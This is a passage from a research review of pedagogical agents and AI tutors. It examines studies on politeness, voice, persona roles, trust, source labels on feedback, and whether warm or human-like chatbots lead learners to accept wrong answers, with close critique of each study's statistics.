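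*Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education* (Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues), a review of agents for schoolchildren, includes two studies that fit the idea that the agent's pointing matters. Learners who knew little about the subject learned more from an animated agent that drew attention to the relevant part of the screen than from one that didn't. Learners who already knew a good deal did not, presumably because they could find the relevant part themselves. It is less clear why prior knowledge would matter so much if gestures worked mainly by making learners feel accompanied.

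### Polite and conversational wording

Most AI tutors cannot gesture, so their wording matters more. The leading experiment on politeness was first published as a conference paper, *The Politeness Effect* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2005), and the same team published a journal article on the effect, also titled *The politeness effect*, in 2008. The team drew on a theory by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who hold that people want both approval and freedom from interference. Speakers therefore soften criticism, which threatens approval, and orders, which threaten freedom.

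Students in the experiment were learning to use a program for modelling factories. A hidden human tutor decided what help each student needed, and an on-screen agent delivered it in a synthesised voice. In the direct condition, the agent might say "Save the factory now." In the polite condition, it might ask whether the student wanted to save the factory, or suggest saving "our factory" together. The agent's appearance, voice and advice were the same in both conditions.

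The polite group averaged 19.5 on the final test and the direct group 15.6, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (*p* = 0.04). That is a large effect for a change of phrasing, but the analysis covers only 37 of the 51 participants. Wang and colleagues excluded students for reasons including technical faults, extreme personality profiles and a high ability to do the task unaided. A tutor's phrasing probably matters least to students who can manage alone, so excluding them likely increased the average effect.

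The small sample is also a problem. With 20 students in one group and 17 in the other, only a difference of about 0.67 standard deviations or more would have been statistically significant, so the experiment would have either missed a modest effect or overestimated it.

The benefit of politeness was much larger among students who had said they preferred indirect help (20.4 against 13.0), and Wang and colleagues saw no difference among the others. This is plausible and would matter for design, because a tutor could ask learners how they like to receive advice. But the comparison is based on 13 students and is one of eight ways Wang and colleagues divided their sample, and some of those divisions were likely to produce a striking contrast by chance.

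Wang and Johnson (2008), in *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System*, reported further evidence that polite feedback can influence motivation and learning, this time in language teaching. Finding the effect in a second subject and a second tutoring system makes chance a less likely explanation.

Conversational wording has a longer experimental record. It usually means addressing the learner directly, for example by saying "your lungs" instead of "the lungs". *Principles of Multimedia Learning Based on Social Cues* (Mayer, 2012) reported that all ten experimental tests favoured conversational wording, with a median effect of 1.3. In the handbook's next edition, *Principles Based on Social Cues in Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, 2014) reported success in 14 of 17 tests and a lower median effect of 0.79.

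If the later count includes the original ten tests, only four of the seven newer ones succeeded. A drop like this is common when the first experiments on an idea are small and the most striking results are published first. A median also gives a tiny experiment as much weight as a large one. Conversational wording probably helps and takes little effort to add, but the median of 0.79 is more likely to be too high than too low.

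Mayer's experiments compared friendly wording, such as "your lungs," with the formal style of a textbook. A language model already says "you" without instruction. The practical question for AI tutors is now whether they should also praise a student's question or claim to have shared the student's confusion, and Mayer's experiments give little guidance on that.

### Expert, motivator and mentor

Amy Baylor and Yanghee Kim studied three roles a tutor can play. An expert provides knowledge, a motivator provides encouragement, and a mentor provides both. *Reconsidering the Voice Principle with Non-native Language Speakers* cites their 2005 work as evidence that on-screen agents can simulate all three.

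Sam is a mentor in this scheme because it both explains the physics and encourages Maya. An earlier experiment, *The split-persona effect with pedagogical agents* (Baylor, 2003), compared one mentor with a pair of characters, an expert and a motivator, who divided the work. Students with the pair learned significantly more and found the agents significantly more valuable.

Students may understand a character more easily when it has one job, and encouragement may confuse the role of a character that also delivers the facts. But the students who saw these roles split also had two characters instead of one, and variety alone might have held their attention. A fairer test would include a pair of mentors who both explain and encourage.

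Separate roles are also attractive when the tutor can be wrong. If one character encourages Maya and another teaches her physics, her affection for the first need not make her more likely to believe the second. Baylor did not test this, but language models make it easy to try.

### What the averages show

Meta-analyses pool many experiments to estimate an average effect. An early one by Schroeder, Adesope and Gilbert (2013) covered 43 studies with 3,088 participants and found that on-screen agents improved learning slightly. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* combined 32 comparisons with 2,104 participants and estimated an average benefit of *g* = 0.20, which would move a learner from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The estimated benefit was larger for two-dimensional characters (*g* = 0.38) than for three-dimensional ones (*g* = 0.11).

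Most other features, including the character's voice, movement and nonverbal communication, made no detectable difference. The meta-analysis presents this as support for the theory that computers are social actors, because if any social cue is enough to produce a social response, a better voice or smoother animation should add little. But the same result would appear if these features had no social effect, or if their effects were too modest to detect in 32 comparisons split into smaller groups.

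The average effect also helps explain why results vary so much between experiments. These comparisons averaged 66 people each, or about 33 per group. If the true effect is 0.20, an experiment of that size will find a statistically significant benefit only about one time in eight. When it does, the measured effect will be about 0.5 or more, at least two and a half times the true effect. Journals that preferred significant results would therefore publish many large effects that later researchers could not repeat. The early results on voice and conversational wording seem to fit this pattern.

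Schoolchildren may benefit more than adults. *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025), a meta-analysis in the *Review of Educational Research*, describes its dataset as the most comprehensive so far. Zhang and colleagues, who cited the manuscript while it was under review, give its estimates as *g* = 0.42 for learning (70 effect sizes) and *g* = 0.48 for motivation (47 effect sizes). Both estimates compare pupils with and without an agent.

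Among earlier reviews, the 2013 meta-analysis found a larger benefit for schoolchildren than for students in higher education, but two later ones found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues note that all of them included few studies of children, so the newer estimate deserves more weight. That estimate doesn't show whether children respond more to characters or whether the software made for them gives more help through the character.

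The figure for motivation is the best support so far for the idea that Sam would make Maya keener. It is harder to tell from experiments like these whether keener pupils learn more. Lester and colleagues hoped that an engaging character would lead pupils to use educational software more often and for longer, with gains that add up over months or years. But every pupil in their experiment designed the same eight plants, so a pupil who would gladly have designed twenty had no chance to learn more by doing so. Short experiments may miss this benefit. They may also make the character seem more appealing than it would be in longer use, since an hour is not long enough for its talking to become annoying, a danger that Lester and colleagues mention.

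Averages are of little help to a designer choosing between characters. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of school pupils that compared one agent with another, and found that pupils did not always learn more with the agents they preferred. In several studies, a pupil's gender or ethnicity affected attitudes to the agent but did not consistently affect test scores.

### The character or the teaching

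Richard Clark and Sunhee Choi raised a more basic objection in the mid-2000s. In many studies, the group with the agent also received explanations, hints or pointing that the other group did not. If that group learned more, the reason might be the extra teaching, which a text box or an arrow could have delivered just as well. A fair comparison would give both groups the same words at the same moments and mark the same part of the diagram, but show the character to only one group.

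Mayer's method offers a partial answer. According to his 2025 lecture slides, he compares a basic lesson with the same lesson plus one added feature, and he has conducted more than 200 experiments. The studies of voice and politeness similarly keep the content constant and vary how it is delivered, so they avoid the objection that the experimental group simply received more teaching.

The better-controlled experiments give only weak support for on-screen characters. When Moreno and colleagues changed only whether the character was visible, scores stayed the same. The voice effect has weakened on retesting. The politeness effect has held up best, but it isn't purely social. "Do you want to save the factory now?" may teach better than "Save the factory now" because the student has to think about whether to do it, not just obey.

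A defender of agents could also reply that character and teaching can't always be separated. A human teacher's gestures, for example, are part of both her manner and her explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that teaching strategies that work for human teachers also worked when agents used them. In one study they describe, primary pupils designing computer games made fewer errors with an agent that stepped in repeatedly than with one that stepped in once or not at all. This is a good reason to build agents that teach well, but it doesn't refute Clark and Choi, because it is evidence for the value of repeated help rather than of the agent's face.

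Choi and Clark's other worry, that a character might burden learners with something extra to attend to, looks exaggerated on average. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents on learners' cognitive load*, pooled 24 studies comparing the mental effort learners reported with and without an agent. The average effect was −0.053, a reduction too small to matter.

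Li and colleagues call the reduction statistically significant, but their confidence interval, from −0.120 to −0.014, is not centred on their estimate. It would be centred if the upper limit were +0.014, but it would then include zero. Agents therefore seem to make almost no difference to the effort learners report. Some of the agents in this analysis were real people on video. Cartoon characters (−0.122) did slightly better than average, consistent with the finding that simple characters teach at least as well as elaborate ones.

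Even when the average effect is near zero, an agent can harm some learners. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, learners under a heavy mental load did better on multiple-choice questions with a neutral agent, while those under a lighter load did better with an enthusiastic one, as cognitive load theory predicts. This suggests that a tutor should become calmer as the problems get harder, though one experiment is weak evidence for that design.

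### Tutors that use generative AI

The objection is much stronger for AI tutors. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generative AI-Powered Pedagogical Agents Improve Learners' Academic Performance Effectively?*, pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of *g* = 0.401. This is twice the 0.20 for older multimedia agents, but the difference does not by itself show that a more lifelike persona doubled the effect.

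A scripted character mostly delivered a lesson that the comparison group could also receive without it. A tutor running on a language model can also answer learners' questions, find mistakes in their work and explain the same point in several ways. Comparing learners who have such a tutor with learners who don't therefore measures the combined effect of this help and the persona. An average effect of 0.4 could mean that the help added 0.4 and the persona added nothing, or that the help added 0.6 and a distracting persona took away 0.2.

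The details that Cheng and colleagues report leave the cause of the effect unclear. The effect was larger when a teacher directed the learning than when students directed their own, which may reflect how classes used the tutor more than its personality. Tutors that combined several channels, instead of using text alone, showed the most promise, but speech and pictures can add information as well as make a tutor more appealing. The tutor's instructional role made no difference. Some of the studies were quasi-experiments, in which the researchers did not assign learners to groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

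To isolate the effect of a tutor's persona, researchers need to give every learner the same AI help and vary only how the tutor delivers it. In *When Warmth Hurts Learning*, Wang and Deng (2026) took a step toward this with an experiment that gave learners an AI tutor with sociability, agency, both or neither. Sociability improved retention and agency improved transfer, but the combination impaired transfer.

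The last result is surprising because two features that each helped with something did harm together. A tutor that is both chatty and assertive may leave the learner too little to do or too much to attend to. The result also fits poorly with social agency theory, which expects a friendly partner to help most on transfer. It is still tentative, because Wang and Deng presented it as a conference poster, and the abstract omits the sample size, the effect sizes and how the sociable and agentic tutors behaved differently.

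An older study suggests that adding social cues to a lesson doesn't always make it feel more social. Dirkin, Mishra and Altermatt (2005), in *All or nothing*, compared four versions of a lesson: text only, voice only, voice with a still picture of the agent, and a fully animated social agent. Students sensed more social presence in the text-only and fully animated versions than in the other two. An incomplete character may draw attention to what it lacks, while plain text lets readers imagine a speaker.

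## Experiments that measured trust in the tutor

By 2000 researchers had a questionnaire for measuring trust in machines, but those who studied on-screen tutors seldom used it. *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans*, published in 2020, notes that educational research on virtual humans had largely ignored trust. The neglect is understandable, since researchers wanted to raise test scores and the lessons were correct, so believing the tutor was part of learning.

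Erin Chiou, Noah Schroeder and Scotty Craig studied trust partly because other ratings, such as those in *The influence of learners' perceptions of virtual humans on learning transfer* (2018), had explained so little of what people learned. They wanted to find out whether trust would explain more. Schroeder and Craig had been among the researchers on the 2018 study.

### Three voices for one character

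A 2020 experiment compared two speech engines with a recorded human voice. A survey program randomly assigned each participant to one voice. Participants took a knowledge test before and after the lesson, and rated their trust in the character and their impressions of it.

The voice did not significantly affect learning, but it did affect trust. The recorded human voice made the best impression overall, and the better speech engine came close. Since the researchers assigned the voices at random and varied nothing else, the voice must have caused the difference in trust. The lesson was equally accurate in all three versions, so reliability does not explain the difference.

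The learners' reaction may have been reasonable, since someone who can't quite make out a word has some reason to be less sure of what she heard. Learners who trusted the character more also tended to rate it as more credible, more engaging and better at helping people learn. The study does not list human-likeness among the qualities related to trust, which suggests that learners trusted the character more because it seemed a good teacher than because it seemed human.

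The result on learning matches most recent experiments on voice, though *Deep Learning with Virtual Agents* (Siegle, 2022) found lower test scores with synthetic voices. The result on trust is less certain, since *A comparison of human and machine-generated voice* (2019) reports no difference in trust between a character with a recorded voice and one with a synthetic voice.

A character can also gain trust without being more persuasive. In *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design*, Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues (2020) varied the voice, animation and drawing style of a character that gave health advice. Natural movement and a recorded voice matched people's idea of a trustworthy counsellor, but the character persuaded people most when it moved least. If tutors work the same way, a trust questionnaire could mislead a designer about which persona would most change learners' beliefs.

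Average trust scores can hide differences among learners. In *Trust Influences Perceptions of Virtual Humans, but Not Necessarily Learning*, Schroeder, Chiou and Craig (2021) used k-means clustering, which groups people with similar scores, to examine how much learners trusted a character with each kind of voice. Trust varied most with the low-quality synthetic voice, less with the better synthetic voice and least with the human recording. A poor voice therefore doesn't lower everyone's trust equally, and some learners seem hardly to mind it.

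Learners' trust influenced how they rated the character's other qualities with the synthetic voices, but had little influence with the human voice. Part of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because trust ratings that are nearly the same for everyone cannot predict much.

That explanation does not account for the result on learning. Trust had little influence on test scores with any of the voices, including the one learners disagreed about most. For a short and accurate lesson, trusting the character more does not seem to help people learn from it. A test on a lesson mostly measures whether people remember its content, and people can remember a claim without believing it, as students in Hovland and Weiss's study did with articles from *Pravda*.

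### Trust in the message and trust in the messenger

In 2023, Schroeder and colleagues measured trust in the information and trust in the character separately, because a learner can find a character unconvincing and still accept what it tells her. The 92 undergraduates watched a five-minute video in which a female character with a human voice corrected four misconceptions about genetically modified food, for example that it involves cloning or injecting hormones. Some heard a script that stated each misconception and then refuted it, while the others heard a plain explanation.

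The choice of script made no significant difference to trust, credibility or learning. Both groups learned, with the average test score rising from about 4.7 to 6.7. Learners rated the information higher than the character for both trust (5.3 against 4.7 out of 7) and credibility (5.8 against 4.6).

The two kinds of trust also correlated differently with test scores. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

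| Rating given after the video | Correlation with the test before it | Correlation with the test after it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Trust in the character | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Credibility of the information | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Credibility of the character | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Only the correlations in the first row are statistically significant. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that trust in the message predicted learning nearly as well as prior knowledge did, and that designers should therefore look for ways to build that trust.

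The comparison with prior knowledge is mistaken because it uses regression slopes in different units. The slope for trust, 0.61, is the gain in the final score that goes with one more point on a seven-point scale. The slope for prior knowledge, 0.64, is the gain that goes with one more correct answer on the first test. A point of trust is a big step, because most learners' ratings lay within a point of the average, whereas first-test scores were more than twice as spread out. Correlations do not depend on units, and prior knowledge had a correlation of 0.55 with the final score. The squared correlations show that prior knowledge accounts for 30% of the variation in final scores and trust in the information accounts for 5%.

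Even the 5% is mostly prior knowledge in disguise. Students who already knew more about the subject trusted the information more, and they also did better on the final test. The usual formula for removing the influence of a third measure gives:

(0.225 − 0.287 × 0.549) / √((1 − 0.287²) × (1 − 0.549²)) ≈ 0.08

With 92 people, a correlation of 0.08 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first test was also a rather unreliable measure of knowledge, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect knowledge that the test missed.

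A correlation like the original 0.23 could arise in at least three ways. Trust might make learners attend more closely and so learn more. Understanding might produce trust, since the students rated the information after watching the video, when they already had some idea whether it made sense. Or prior knowledge might raise both trust and learning. The calculation above favours the third explanation, which Schroeder and colleagues also raise, on the grounds that people who know a subject are better able to tell whether information about it is sound.

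Trust in the character showed no sign of depending on knowledge. But trust in the message may be partly a judgement about the content, the kind a learner needs to make when a tutor can be wrong.

Nobody in this line of research has established whether a persona can change trust in the message. The 2020 experiment changed trust in the character, but Schroeder and colleagues say it is unclear whether voice, appearance or role would also affect trust in the information. The two ratings were related in their data, so it is plausible that trust in the character somewhat affects trust in the information. Sam's friendliness is harmless if it affects only Maya's opinion of Sam, but not if it also makes her surer that the ball's acceleration is zero.

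### Learners' doubts about whether an AI cares

Other experiments change only who learners think is teaching them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, one person played both the "human" and the "AI" tutor. The 27 participants, all students on introductory programming courses, explained in plain English what short pieces of Python code did. The two text-chat sessions lasted about half an hour each. The researchers told students that the supposed AI's replies were slow on purpose, to give students time to reflect.

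The largest difference was in relatedness, the sense of connection with the tutor. The median score was 19 out of 24 with the human label and 16 with the AI label (*p* = 0.038). Median enjoyment was 11 out of 12 with the human label and 10 with the AI label (*p* = 0.048). Neither difference met the study's significance threshold, which was set at 0.0125 because the study compared four outcomes. Students' sense of their own competence was the same under both labels.

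The interviews make the difference in relatedness more believable. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care, and "The tutor cares about me" was one of the survey statements whose ratings differed most between the two labels. One student objected to the AI's "haha" because it wasn't actually laughing. *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback*, from the Swiss university EPFL, reports that many students in related research there made a similar complaint: "the AI doesn't know me as a person".

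Doubts like these concern what Lee and See call purpose, and need not affect how competent a learner thinks the tutor is. A student can think that Sam's physics is excellent even if its sympathy seems fake. Designers who add expressions of care to win trust may therefore be adding the cue that learners are least inclined to believe.

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* describes a 2009 study by Lipnevich and Smith in which some students who believed a computer had written their feedback discounted its praise because they assumed it was programmed to praise everyone.

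Some students were less sceptical. One said the AI's affirmations motivated them to keep going, and another welcomed encouragement from either tutor. Twenty students spoke positively of the AI tutor and 19 of the human. Five felt more pressure or anxiety with the human, which some found uncomfortable and others found useful. Shy students may ask more questions of a tutor they don't believe is judging them, even if they doubt its sincerity.

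The study was small and included no trust questionnaire or test of learning. For the first ten participants, the tutor also had information about which role they were playing, though a later check of the chat logs found no clear sign that this made a difference.

### Why studies of labelled feedback disagree

In larger experiments, researchers have asked students directly about credibility and trust, mostly using written feedback on the students' work. The results differ even on which label students trust more.

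Several experiments found that students preferred people to AI. Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, had 472 students evaluate feedback and then told them whether a human or an AI had provided it. Evaluations of the AI's feedback fell after the disclosure, and students considered the AI a significantly less credible provider. *GenAI or Teacher?*, a conference paper on 73 university students, reports that the students rated both kinds of feedback similarly until they learned the source, then lowered their ratings of the AI's feedback and raised their ratings of the teacher's.

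Trainee teachers in *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) had to guess who had written their feedback. Feedback actually written by a language model had the highest average usefulness rating, 7.5, compared with 7.2 for experts and 6.0 for fellow students. Feedback that the trainees *believed* came from a language model had the lowest, 5.9. Ratings differed greatly by believed source, but the belief may not have caused all of the difference, since some trainees probably guessed "AI" because they thought the feedback was poor.

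Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people put more trust in a feedback provider labelled as a language model or as a human. In *Embracing LLM Feedback*, Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus (2024) told 169 German students that feedback came from either an educator or a language model, and the students considered the model more trustworthy. The same researchers had found a similar preference in 2023. But when Ruwe and Kuklick (2026) repeated the comparison with 173 students in *Quality counts?*, the language-model label made the provider seem less trustworthy. Abendschein and colleagues (2024) also found higher ratings of competence, trustworthiness and goodwill for a grader labelled human.

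One reason for the disagreement is that trustworthiness has several parts, which researchers commonly divide into expertise, integrity and benevolence. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* reports that the AI's advantage in Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus's work was mainly in expertise. Students could easily think that a machine knows more than a teacher but cares less. The overall score would then depend on how many of the survey's questions are about expertise and how many are about benevolence.

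The studies also differ in design. In the disclosure studies, each student compared a person with a machine and had to decide whether to revise a rating they had just given. This draws students' attention to the source and suggests to them that it should matter. Ruwe's students each saw only one label, so they did not compare providers.

This does not explain why Ruwe's own results changed, because each student in both of her experiments saw only one label. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus suggest that people start out biased in favour of AI systems because they assume the systems are capable and objective. By the time of the later study, students may have had enough experience with chatbots to lose this bias. Another possible explanation is that Ruwe and Kuklick showed every student both good and poor feedback, and the poor feedback reduced trust in the AI more than in the educator. Neither explanation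 has been tested directly.

The studies agree more closely that a label usually affects opinions of the provider more than opinions of the feedback. Ruwe and Kuklick's students rated detailed feedback above sparse feedback whichever label it carried, and the quality of the feedback mattered more than the label. Abendschein and colleagues' students rated the human grader more highly but didn't consistently prefer its feedback. The study of genetically modified food found the same difference between opinions of the messenger and opinions of the message. However, Nazaretsky and colleagues found that disclosure also lowered ratings of the feedback.

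### When learners do not believe the label

These experiments assume that students believe what the researchers tell them. Morris and Maes (2026) tested this assumption in *Same Feedback, Different Source*. Their 148 participants worked through an online tutorial on making pictures with code, and a language model commented on their programs at four points. One group waited five seconds for comments labelled as AI, and another waited a minute. A third group also waited a minute but was told that a human teaching assistant had written the comments.

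Of the 50 people in the third group, 23 did not believe the label. Those who believed it or weren't sure worked an average of 15.8 minutes per module, compared with 12.4 minutes for people who had waited equally long for AI feedback. The difference just missed the corrected threshold for significance (*p* = 0.013, against a required 0.01). The believers did not rate the feedback as significantly more helpful, so a questionnaire about the feedback would not have detected any effect of the label on their effort.

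Participants who disbelieved the claim of human involvement did worse than those who were told the truth. They wrote shorter and simpler programs, and 26% said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. Morris and Maes suggest that learners who suspect a pretence lose interest in the task. They infer that honest AI labelling is safer when learners would not believe a claim of human involvement.

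The benefit of believing that the feedback came from a human is uncertain, because learners were randomly assigned to hear that claim but not to believe it. Those who were enjoying themselves may have been more willing to think that a person was reading their work. A fairer comparison includes everyone who was told that the feedback was human, whether or not they believed it. The reported effect sizes imply that the disbelievers spent roughly 8.5 minutes on each module, which brings the average for the whole "human" group to about 12.4 minutes, the same as for the AI-label group.

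Disbelief may also have weakened the results of *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, which did not check whether students believed the labels. Several students thought the "human" tutor sounded like an AI, and one called it "scripted". If many students doubted the label, a convincing one could change relatedness by more than three points.

### Trust ratings when the tutor is right

The lessons in the voice experiments and the study of genetically modified food were entirely accurate, which makes the trust ratings hard to interpret. When a tutor is never wrong, any increase in trust brings the learner's opinion closer to the tutor's real reliability. By that standard, the human voice in the 2020 experiment improved trust calibration. If the same voice had read a script full of errors, the same increase in trust would have moved learners towards over-reliance, in the sense of accepting wrong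 answers.

When a tutor's lesson is accurate, researchers also can't tell careful learners from credulous ones. A learner might rate her trust in the tutor 6 out of 7 because she has checked its reasoning or because she likes its voice. To find out which, researchers would need to see how she responds when the tutor makes a mistake.

In the data on genetically modified food, students who knew more at the start trusted the information more, with a correlation of 0.29. If the video had contained several false claims and trust in the message is a judgement of the content, the correlation should turn negative, because the students who knew most would be the most likely to object. If it stayed positive, the rating would be measuring something closer to general goodwill, and a persona that kept knowledgeable students trusting a bad lesson would be a concern.

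Learners who trust a tutor less do not necessarily use it less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, who trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often because it was always available and asking it was not embarrassing. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but admitted using it "way more than I probably should". Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the researchers relied on students' own accounts of their reliance instead of observing it. If this is common, a label that lowers trust in a tutor might do little to protect students from its errors.

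*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* gives the best view among these experiments of how learners react to a tutor's mistakes, because the human who played both the "AI" and the "human" tutor made some by accident. Students reported mistakes equally often under each label. Noticing one lowered their opinion of the tutor, but they usually excused it, especially if the tutor admitted it. "We humans make mistakes," said one student whose correct answer the "human" had marked wrong. The "AI" accepted another student's answer that reversed the meaning of the code. That student blamed the AI's poor memory, but discovered the error only after seeing the model answers. Without them, the student would have finished the problem with a false belief and no reason to trust the tutor less.

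## Experiments on whether human-like chatbots get wrong answers accepted

A persona causes over-reliance if people accept errors from it that they would have rejected from a plainer system. Several researchers have tested for this or measured reliance in other ways, but mostly with paid adults who were answering trivia questions or weighing advice. Few participants were trying to learn a subject.

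### Forgiving a human-like machine

*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments. Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features. In a study of robots, Natarajan and Gombolay found that anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust and compliance.

In *Almost Human* (2016), Ewart de Visser and colleagues studied how an agent's mistakes affect trust. In three experiments, people took advice from an agent presented as a computer, an avatar or a person. Trust fell when the advice became unreliable, but it fell less for the more human-like agents, which the researchers called trust resilience. This difference between agents was larger when people were more uncertain, and it largely disappeared when all the agents made human-like attempts to repair trust.

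Resilience can be good or bad for a learner. If a tutor is right 99% of the time, a learner who gives up on it after one mistake loses a lot of good help. But if the mistake shows that the tutor can't handle a certain kind of problem, she should trust it less on those problems. Resilience also matters only once she has noticed a mistake, so it makes no difference for Maya if she believes what Sam told her about the ball.

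The finding on repair may matter more for AI tutors than the finding on appearance. A language model usually apologises when a user corrects it, whether or not it has a face. Users may therefore now give a text-only chatbot much of the forgiveness that people gave only to avatars in 2016.

### A warm chatbot and a neutral one

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth on 199 paid adults, who answered six multiple-choice questions with its help. The chatbot gave each person right answers to three randomly chosen questions and wrong answers to the other three. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the 19th century. The wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which spreads disease but doesn't eat people.

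Half of the participants, chosen at random, got a warm chatbot, and the rest got a neutral one. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers. Its versions opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot questions, press a web search button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

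The coefficients that Yazan and colleagues report imply these rates for a typical participant on a typical question:

| Outcome | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right answer | 75% | 85% | 0.057 |
| Agrees with a wrong answer | 35% | 53% | 0.030 |
| Finds the right answer when the chatbot is wrong | 15% | 12% | 0.347 |

These figures are for someone who was average on the other measures and whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong. Averaged over everyone, the gaps in agreement would be somewhat smaller. The estimates are also imprecise. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 3.9 times.

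In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing with the chatbot by 2.05 when it was wrong and 1.93 when it was right, which is practically the same. The researchers stress that only the effect for wrong answers was significant, but one *p*-value was just below 0.05 and the other just above it, which is no reason to think that warmth worked differently in the two cases. Warmth seems to have made people readier to agree with whatever the chatbot told them, as source credibility theory predicts. Even this is uncertain, because the effect was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.077) when the researchers analysed all the answers together.

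Accepting more errors from the warm chatbot did not clearly lower people's accuracy, partly because they also accepted more of its right answers. Each question also had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily choose another wrong one. Over all six questions, accuracy was slightly but not significantly higher with the warm chatbot. This chatbot was wrong half the time, far more often than a good tutor would be.

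The researchers wanted questions that chatbots still get wrong, so they looked for topics on which sources conflict. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. They counted 2009 (France) as right and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, but acknowledged in their notes that there is a case for Estonia. Some participants counted as accepting an error on that question may have read a reasonable web page that gave the Estonian date.

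### Whether the effect is indirect

Yazan and colleagues describe the influence of warmth as indirect and subconscious. In statistics, an indirect effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, warmth might increase trust, which might then increase agreement. Yazan and colleagues did not test for this, which would have required measuring the intermediate step and estimating how much of the effect passes through it. They seem to mean that warmth affected agreement without affecting checking or accuracy, and that participants rarely mentioned it.

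If anything, their analysis points to a direct effect of warmth. It controls for people's trust in chatbots, their confidence, how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot, and how many pages they visited, so the doubled odds are the part of warmth's effect that did not pass through any of these.

Adjusting for these measures is also a problem because the researchers took all of them after participants had seen the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot's warmth changed these measures, adjusting for them may hide part of warmth's effect or distort it. A simple comparison of the two randomly assigned groups would be easier to interpret.

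The evidence that the effect is subconscious is that only seven people mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the seven counted warmth against it, including one who said it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". But people leave a lot out of such answers, so asking everyone directly whether the chatbot's manner had affected them would have been a better test.

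The researchers also dropped anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, to remove people who made no effort. But people who over-relied on the chatbot to an extreme degree could meet the same criteria. If the warm chatbot produced more such people, dropping them would have hidden some of its effect.

### Who checks the answers

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never did. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answer made a significant difference. This suggests that people were following existing habits, though a session of about 20 minutes is too short to show this with confidence.

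People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to check the answers. Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they measured it after the last question. Someone who had looked up the answers and found that the chatbot was wrong would have good reason to report low trust. So checking may have lowered trust, as well as low trust leading people to check.

Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate. The researchers had taken the wrong options from misleading search results, which makes this less surprising. People who consulted other AI tools did better overall, and Yazan and colleagues recommend this as a way to check answers. But they did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several AI tools.

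### Three cues tested separately

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and either a friendly or a mechanical style. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations, chosen at random. Participants then rated how human the adviser seemed and how far they trusted its competence (cognitive trust) and its goodwill (affective trust).

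The friendly style made the adviser seem 0.29 points more human on a seven-point scale, and the photo made it seem 0.20 points more human. The name made almost no difference. None of the cues, alone or combined, significantly changed cognitive or affective trust. However, people who found the adviser more human tended to trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

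Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues change how human the adviser seems, which then changes trust. The correlations are weak evidence for this. People were randomly assigned to see different cues, so the groups should have been alike in other ways, but how human the adviser seemed to each person was not randomly assigned. Someone who likes chatbots, or who thought the investment advice was sensible, might rate both human-likeness and trust highly without either causing the other.

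A study of an AI assistant on Reddit suggests one possible explanation for such a correlation. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 270 users. After they controlled for how intelligent the assistant seemed, people who found it more human no longer reliably rated its ability higher, though they still rated it more benevolent. Perhaps a system that seems intelligent also seems both human and able. These ratings were correlational too, so seeming human could instead make a system seem intelligent.

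Still, the lack of an effect on trust in the adviser experiment doesn't refute the theory. In the data, each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.218 more points of cognitive trust and 0.401 more points of affective trust. If that link were entirely causal, the friendly style should have added:

Cognitive trust: 0.29 × 0.218 ≈ 0.06 points, or 0.07 standard deviations

Affective trust: 0.29 × 0.401 ≈ 0.12 points, or 0.10 standard deviations

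With about 628 people in each group, the experiment had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting the first difference and a two-in-five chance of detecting the second, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Any effect it missed would be tiny, because the cues barely changed how human the adviser seemed. The eight designs together explained only 1.6% of the variation in that rating.

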